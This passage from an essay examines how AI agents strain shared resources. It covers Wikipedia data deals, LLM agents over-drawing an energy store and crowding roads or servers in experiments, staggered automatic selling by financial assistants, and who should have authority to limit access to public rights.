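In *Mining the commons*, Khattar and Kostakis (2026) see the deals as uncomfortably close to enclosure, the historical process in which landowners fenced off shared land for private gain. Volunteers wrote the encyclopedia for everyone, and AI companies now use it to build products that only they own. Khattar and Kostakis still call a price on commercial use at this scale a minimum condition of reciprocity. In their view, charging becomes enclosure when the terms are opaque, a few companies dominate, and the community has no real oversight.

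Khattar and Kostakis worry mainly that if a few AI companies supplied much of the foundation's income, they could influence its decisions by threatening to leave. They propose capping the share of the budget that comes from any one company or industry, and reserving some of the money for smaller language editions and support for contributors. They give no example of a company that has used such influence, so their concern is a reason to publish the terms of the deals rather than evidence that the deals have already done harm.

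A price also works better here than at the parking office because the company that pays can reduce the waste. If it pays for every file, it has a reason not to download the same one repeatedly. If it also pays for pages that its assistant opens during a user's search, it has a reason to limit the assistant to five pages instead of 20. The company might pass the extra cost on to users through their subscriptions, but nobody would lose the right to read Wikipedia.

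### Telling agents about the problem

Rules written for people rely on those people being able to understand a shortage and adjust to it. When AI agents act for them, it also matters whether the agents adjust.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, gave four agents a shared store of electricity. In each round, an agent could add spare power during the day and request power at night. The store also renewed itself. With capacity K and current level S, it gained

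r S (1 − S / K)

per round, where r sets the speed of renewal. The gain is greatest when the store is half full, much as a fish population grows fastest at a medium size. After using their own supplies, the agents together needed 11 kilowatt-hours a night from the store.

When the store could renew at least that much, the agents kept it in good condition. When the most it could renew was 9.2, 29 of the 30 groups nearly emptied it within 24 rounds. Each agent used 10 kilowatt-hours a night, and if all four had used about 5% less, their withdrawals would have roughly matched the renewal. Their prompt included a warning that heavy use could leave the group with less later. Longer reasoning helped Gemini a great deal, but not GPT or Grok.

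This looks like Hardin's pasture, but self-interest alone does not explain it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that even selfish users would preserve the store if they gave enough weight to their own future supply. The agents could not talk, see one another's withdrawals or agree on rules, so the experiment left out most of what Ostrom had found useful. The experiment shows what may happen in an unmanaged commons, but the researchers did not test any way of managing one.

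A warning about crowding can make matters worse. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 copies of a GPT model choose between two roads every day. If n of the N drivers take a road, the trip lasts

20 + 80 n / N

minutes, or 60 when the drivers split evenly. Told only which road had been less crowded the day before, the agents averaged 64 minutes. The researchers then added a sentence saying that many drivers were expected to see the same tip and switch, so the emptier road might become congested. The average rose to 95 minutes. About 96% of the agents stayed on the crowded road to avoid a crowd that never came. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, any of the 47 could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching, but they rarely did.

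The researchers gave the same warning to separate groups that mixed agents with people. In groups of 15 agents and five people, the agents' trips averaged 80 minutes and the people's 44. The formula explains the gap, since trips last 80 minutes for the agents and 40 for the people if all the agents take one road and all the people take the other. The people soon learned which road the agents avoided. In a real city, people who let an assistant choose their road would have had longer trips, and by crowding onto one road they would have shortened the trips of those who chose for themselves.

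Ezaki and colleagues found that the warning helped when only some agents received it. In groups of 20 agents, they warned five and showed the others the previous day's travel times. The average travel time was 65 minutes, compared with 71 when they warned nobody and 95 when they warned everybody. The right number of warnings probably depends on the model. Warning every agent added only about three minutes with Claude Haiku and five with Gemini, while agents running a newer GPT model at its default settings crowded one road even without the warning. A provider would have to test such a message on a large group of agents before sending it to users' assistants. Warning the parking office doesn't carry the same risk, because only one office would react.

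### Giving agents different instructions

Correct evidence that a resource has recovered can also cause crowding. In Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, nine agents each had one job and a last chance to send it to one of two servers. Server A could take six jobs and server B two, so the group could finish eight. All nine agents had the same correct evidence that A was working again after a failure. With four of the five models tested, nearly every agent chose A, which completed six jobs while B was idle. Telling agents that nine of them were competing did not solve the problem in the two models tested with this message.

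Ezaki and colleagues then gave each agent a random number without explaining what it was for. When the nine numbers were different, the average number of completed jobs rose from 6.00 to 7.25 with one GPT model and from 5.04 to 7.25 with Gemini. When all nine agents in a group received the same number, the averages were 5.12 and 5.50. Claude Haiku did not use the numbers until a rule specified which meant A and which meant B, and it then completed about 7.5 jobs on average.

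If each agent independently chooses A with the same probability, the best average is 7.4 jobs, at a probability of 0.74. Too many agents will sometimes choose the same server by chance, so only a scheduler that assigns each job can reliably finish eight. Crowding did no harm when only six jobs were left or when there was time for a second attempt. A provider therefore needs to know the capacity before deciding whether to spread users out.

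Capacity also matters in Johnson (2026), *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*. Seven small language models, including the old GPT-2, repeatedly decided whether to use a resource that had room for one to six of them. When there was room for fewer than about half of them, groups of different models that learned from experience overloaded the resource more often than a group of simple agents. These groups almost never overloaded it when there was plenty of room.

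The title claims too much, because the comparison was uneven. Johnson had each simple agent try to use the resource with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents. In effect, the simple agents were given the right limit by someone who knew the capacity, while the other agents never learned the capacity. The experiment is better evidence that setting a limit helps than that intelligence does harm. Even with the right limit, agents that act at random can overload the resource. If seven agents each have a 2/7 chance of using a resource with room for two, they will overload it about a third of the time.

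### Staggering automatic sales

Financial advice offers a more practical way to make similar agents act differently. Kohli tested several changes in the simulated market and compared the worst falls that the assistants' own trading caused.

| Change | Effect on these falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers instead of today's mix | No measurable change |
| Random changes to each assistant's opinions | Up to 12% larger |
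| Trades spread over five days | 24% smaller |
| Different settings for clients' automatic rules | 52% smaller |
| A cap on the assistants' combined trading on heavy days | 35% smaller |
| The last three together | 63% smaller |

Different settings let clients keep their protection without all selling at once. For example, one assistant might cut a client's holdings after a 12% loss and another after an 18% loss. The random changes to opinions backfired because they made the assistants trade far more, which cost clients up to 2.3% a year.

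The best remedy depends on what triggers the selling. When every assistant reacted to volatility, varying the settings reduced the falls by 65%, and slowing trading reduced them by 19%. When they all reacted to clients' losses, slowing trading reduced the falls by 34%, while varying the settings made no clear difference. With all three measures in place, the cap limited trading on 0.7% of days, compared with 14.6% when used alone.

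Kohli found no measurable cost to clients on average, and the combined measures reduced the falls by 59–70% under 14 other sets of assumptions. But all these results come from one simulator. An average can also hide individual losses, as it did on the two roads. If a crash continues, a client whose assistant sells at 18% does worse than a neighbour whose assistant sells at 12%, and might reasonably ask who chose that setting. Platforms could let clients pick from a range, or assign settings at random and tell them they have done so.

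### Who may decide that there are too many

The more a response takes away from people who have done nothing wrong, the stronger the authority it needs. A driver whose assistant refuses to help may lose the chance to appeal, while a client whose sale takes five days can still sell.

A provider has authority over its own product. It can remove a button that offers an appeal to everyone who uploads a photo of a ticket. It can tell drivers when their case looks weak and leave the decision to them. If the typical appeal grew from two pages to six because assistants pad their text, it can also make the letters shorter without removing any good arguments. But it has no mandate to decide how many people may use a public right, and it doesn't know how much work the office can handle.

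*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes agents that one organisation controls, agents that several organisations run under agreed rules, and agents in open environments with no central authority. The more open the system, the more its safety depends on shared rules, public infrastructure and collective action. The report is mainly concerned with failures between agents, but parking appeals from competing assistants are in much the same position, because no provider can solve the problem alone when its users can switch to another.

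Some shared resources have an obvious body to decide. A financial supervisor is already responsible for protecting the whole market, so it can require platforms to vary their automatic rules. Wikipedia's volunteers have a strong claim to a say in the Wikimedia Foundation's contracts. These decisions also leave people's basic freedom to trade or read intact.

The parking office knows its own capacity best, but it may not be impartial. If the council keeps the money from fines, it gains when people give up on their appeals. Schmitz and colleagues note that some governments tolerate, or even deliberately keep, procedures that discourage people from claiming what they are owed. An office with that incentive could leave posts unfilled and then announce that there were too many appeals.

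The legislature that created the right to appeal should therefore decide whether to restrict it, after hearing from both drivers and the council. It could set a maximum wait in advance and require the council to add staff or stop collecting disputed fines whenever waits exceeded that limit. This would give the council a reason to shorten the queue and issue fewer doubtful tickets.
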